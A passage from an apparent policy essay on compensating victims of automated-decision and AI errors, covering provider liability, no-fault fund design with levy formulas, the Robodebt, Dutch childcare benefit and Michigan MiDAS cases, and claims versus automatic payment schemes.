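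This was the position in October, and it may be changing. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, describes a White House task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. No known official document confirms this. Such a change would limit penalties from regulators but not lawsuits by victims. A House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

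The American debate is mostly about agents that hack or escape control. Relying on existing law may work when one company loses millions and can afford lawyers, but it does much less for 5,000 people who each have an expected loss of $200 a year.

### Making model providers pay for misclassification

When a court's risk tool wrongly labels a defendant dangerous, the defendant may spend months in jail as a result. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that marginalised groups suffer most of the harm from such errors, and that liability should shift the cost of that harm to the companies that provide the models or, in some circumstances, to the decision-makers who use them.

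Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It is trained on records of new arrests, because nobody has records of all new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model will overestimate their risk of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a standard regression model on the COMPAS data and attributed about 79% of the racial bias in its output to the data and 21% to the model. The exact split applies to their model, not to COMPAS, but it undermines the defence that a model only reproduces bias already present in society.

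They expect liability to give providers a reason to choose the right outcome to predict. It would also help people who are numerous but too poor to organise easily against a company. Once someone had proved that a system's results were discriminatory, the provider would have to show that its data and its choice of what to predict were adequate. This shift in the burden of proof may matter more than the size of the damages. A defendant in jail can hardly prove that they would have committed no crime if released, but the provider can explain why it used arrests to measure crime.

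Critics reply that correcting such models makes them less accurate, which leads to more crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. That is right, but they have no direct measure of crime, so they can't check whether a correction is the right size.

Correcting a lending model may still leave lenders or borrowers with losses. In one mortgage study, a correction cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to about 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and other applicants gained too. But the model's approval rate for applicants whom the historical data marked as refused rose by 362%. Some of those refusals were probably unjust, so approving those applicants would not be an error. Others may have been sound, in which case the lender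 loses money and the borrower may lose a home.

Providers should pay when they chose what the model predicts. If a police force lowers the match threshold, or an employer uses a tool for a job it wasn't built for, the deployer should bear more of the cost. Victims shouldn't have to work out how much each party owes. The European Union lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek the others' shares from them. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American rules on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor pays its share and must prove any claim that it owes less.

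### Designing a no-fault fund

A fund can pay people without deciding whether anyone was careless. The Product Liability Directive lets countries compensate victims through a scheme, preferably without public money, if nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has worked on this principle since 1988. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs it, the programme had paid about 5 billion dollars on roughly 12,000 successful claims by 2025, or about 400,000 dollars each. Although the programme is no-fault, it had dismissed slightly more claims than it paid. It caps payments for pain and suffering, and payments for a death, at 250,000 dollars each.

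An AI fund should define eligibility by the kind of error, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, because covering only people with a trait on an official list would exclude everyone in pattern C. It should also cover people who never chose the system, like job applicants or people in a police database. The time limit for claims should start when a person learns of the error, since many victims of automated decisions find out years later.

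Causation is harder to establish. The vaccine programme has a table of injuries and presumes that the vaccine caused any that appear within a set time after the injection. Hilbert adds that about 60% of the programme's awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding on causation. Compensation for radiation exposure requires only that the exposure was as likely as not to have caused the harm.

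A threshold of this kind can deny compensation to every victim in a group. Suppose a lender's system has refused 1,000 dialect speakers, and a tester establishes that 400 of the refusals were wrong but can't tell which. Each applicant has a 40% chance of being a victim, so under a 50% rule nobody is paid, whereas all 1,000 would qualify if 600 refusals had been wrong. If each of the 400 wrong refusals caused a 500-dollar loss, the fund could instead pay every applicant 40% of that, or 200 dollars. The total would be 200,000 dollars, which equals the group's loss, but each victim would be 300 dollars short and 600 people would receive 200 dollars they had not lost. For small sums, these errors seem acceptable because paying everyone the same amount avoids 1,000 investigations. For large sums, the fund should pay for a review of each case.

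Fixed sums involve a similar compromise. If half of the 2,000 errors cost the user 100 dollars and half cost 900, a flat payment of 500 gives the first half too much and the second half too little. Assessing every case at 150 dollars each would add 300,000 dollars to the 1 million paid in compensation, for a total of 1.3 million. The fund could instead pay 500 dollars by default and assess only those who ask for more. If everyone who lost 900 dollars asked, assessments would cost 150,000 dollars, but the fund would overpay the other 1,000 cases by 400 dollars each, bringing the total to 1.55 million. Users would receive 400,000 dollars more than if every case were assessed, and half of them would be paid without waiting for an assessment.

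The usual objection to no-fault funds is that they make companies less careful, because if every company pays the same levy, none gains much by making fewer errors. Suppose ten deployers of equal size share a fund. Nine make 1,000 errors a year each and the tenth makes 11,000. At 500 dollars an error, the fund pays out 10 million dollars a year. A flat levy charges each deployer 1 million, so the nine careful ones subsidise the tenth.

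A fund can blend the two ways of charging. If *L* is the fund's total payout, *n* the number of deployers, *L<sub>j</sub>* the payout for deployer *j*'s own errors and λ the weight on its own record, its contribution is:

$$C_j=(1-\lambda)\frac{L}{n}+\lambda L_j$$

If deployer *j* takes steps that reduce the payout by *s*, its contribution falls by:

$$s\left[\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{n}\right]$$

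Suppose the tenth deployer could halve its errors for 600,000 dollars a year, saving the fund 2.75 million. Under a flat levy, where λ is zero, its contribution would fall by only 275,000 dollars, so it would have no financial reason to act. With λ at one half, its contribution would fall by about 1.5 million. The repair is financially worthwhile here for any λ above about 0.13. The objection is therefore a reason to reject flat levies, but not funds in general.

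A small deployer's record is also noisy. A deployer with 1,000 users and the average error rate would have about 20 errors in a typical year, but could easily have 12 or 28. Insurers that cover workplace accidents handle this by giving an employer's own record more weight the larger the employer is, and an AI fund could do the same. The fund would also need the rules against turning away high-risk users, because deployers could lower a levy based on errors by refusing those users, just as they could lower an insurance premium.

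### What three governments repaid

Governments have had to repay large numbers of people after automated systems made decisions about them. The three cases below show how long repayment takes and who is left out, though none of them involved a modern language model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked welfare payments against tax records. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated a mismatch with the income they had reported as a debt. Someone who worked for half the year and properly claimed benefits in the other half could appear to owe thousands of dollars. In 2021, Federal Court Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected 751 million from about 381,000 of them.

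Refunds began in 2020. The government knew what each person had paid, so most people got their money back without proving anything. Compensation beyond the refund took longer. A settlement in 2021 provided $112 million, less than $300 for each eligible person, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. People who had received a demand but paid nothing got no refund, however much distress the demand had caused.

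In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's benefits back because of a small mistake or a missing document. Officials made many of these decisions, but a risk model helped choose whom they checked. In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

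In December 2020 the Dutch government promised 30,000 euros to every parent it had wronged. About 69,000 people applied, and by 2025 officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them. The fixed sum gave many families something fairly quickly, but it was far too little for those who had lost a home or a business. They had to ask for an individual assessment, and many were still waiting in 2025. The first scheme also left out the children, and a later one added payments of up to 10,000 euros for them.

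From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS, which wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Claimants had faced penalties of four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. By 2017 the state had returned about $21 million. Victims who also wanted damages had to fight over whether they had sued in time and whether they could sue the state for damages at all. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled for them on the second point in 2022, and the state then settled for $20 million, seven years after they had sued.

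In all three cases, money that the government had taken was the easiest to return, because its records showed the amounts. Consequential losses, such as eviction or bankruptcy, left hardly any trace in those records. Most commercial AI errors cause losses that are more like these than like a wrongful debt. The deployer has a log of what its system produced, but not of what the user did next.

### Claims or automatic payments

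Suppose the service in pattern B offers 500 dollars to anyone who reports an error, and users claim for one error in five. It pays 200,000 dollars for 400 errors. Users bear the other 800,000 dollars, an expected loss of 160 dollars a year for each of the 5,000 people at risk.

That average can hide a second inequality. If half of the 5,000 are confident writers who claim for one error in three, and the other half claim for one in 15, the overall rate is still one in five, but the confident half receives about 167,000 dollars and the other half about 33,000. A claims process that requires a long form in standard English could easily produce a gap like this among dialect speakers.

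Automatic payment doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. The difficulty is finding the errors. If the deployer checks every answer before sending it, it can correct the mistakes and has nothing to compensate. Automatic payment is therefore most useful for past errors that come to light later, for instance when a developer repairs a model. The deployer can run last year's requests through the repaired version and look for answers that change. Say 10,000 answers change, and a person checks each of them for 5 dollars and finds 1,800 of the 2,000 errors. If users also claim for one in five of the errors that this process misses, the results are:

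| | Claims only | Automatic payment, plus claims for missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors paid for | 400 | 1,840 |
| Total paid to users | 200,000 dollars | 920,000 dollars |
| Cost of checking answers | none | 50,000 dollars |
| Loss that users still bear | 800,000 dollars | 80,000 dollars |
| Remaining expected loss for each of the 5,000 | 160 dollars | 16 dollars |

This method works equally well in pattern C, because it finds wrong answers even when no one knows which trait the victims share. But it needs a year of stored requests, which can be very sensitive, and a reasonable estimate of what each error cost. The estimate is easy to make if a system charged the wrong fee, but much harder if it gave bad advice that the user may have ignored.

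Without outside pressure, a deployer would rather not look for errors, because in this example finding them costs it 770,000 dollars more than waiting for claims. A fund or regulator could remove that advantage by having an independent tester estimate the total number of errors. In pattern B, checking 10,000 requests from people with the trait would cost 50,000 dollars and should give an estimate within about 10% of the true 2,000 errors. If the deployer had paid for only 400, it would owe the fund about 800,000 dollars for the rest, which the fund could divide among the 5,000 people with the trait at 160 dollars each. Ignoring errors would then cost the deployer as much as paying for them. In pattern C, the fund would have to hold the money until someone identified the people harmed. The estimate would also be much rougher, because checks spread over all users find few errors.

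### What money cannot repair

No payment in the Dutch affair could give families back the years they spent apart. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents outside their homes, although it couldn't say how many placements resulted from the benefit demands. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Compensation can't make up for these deaths, but it may help the families with costs, and they may value a formal admission that the debts were false.

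Other harms continue until somebody corrects them. A false fraud finding may stay on a person's record and count against their next application, and a wrongful rejection may leave a career gap that later employers hold against the applicant. Payment should then come with a corrected record, notice of the correction to anyone who received the false information, and a fresh decision by someone who doesn't rely on the same system. An employer can't always offer a job that has since gone to someone else, but it can interview the applicant for the next one.

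Deployers can also keep paying compensation instead of fixing the problem. In pattern B, a deployer could compensate the same 5,000 people every year for wrong answers, even though checking their requests would prevent those errors at a quarter of the cost. If the same group appears in a fund's claims two years in a row, the fund should be able to require the checks.
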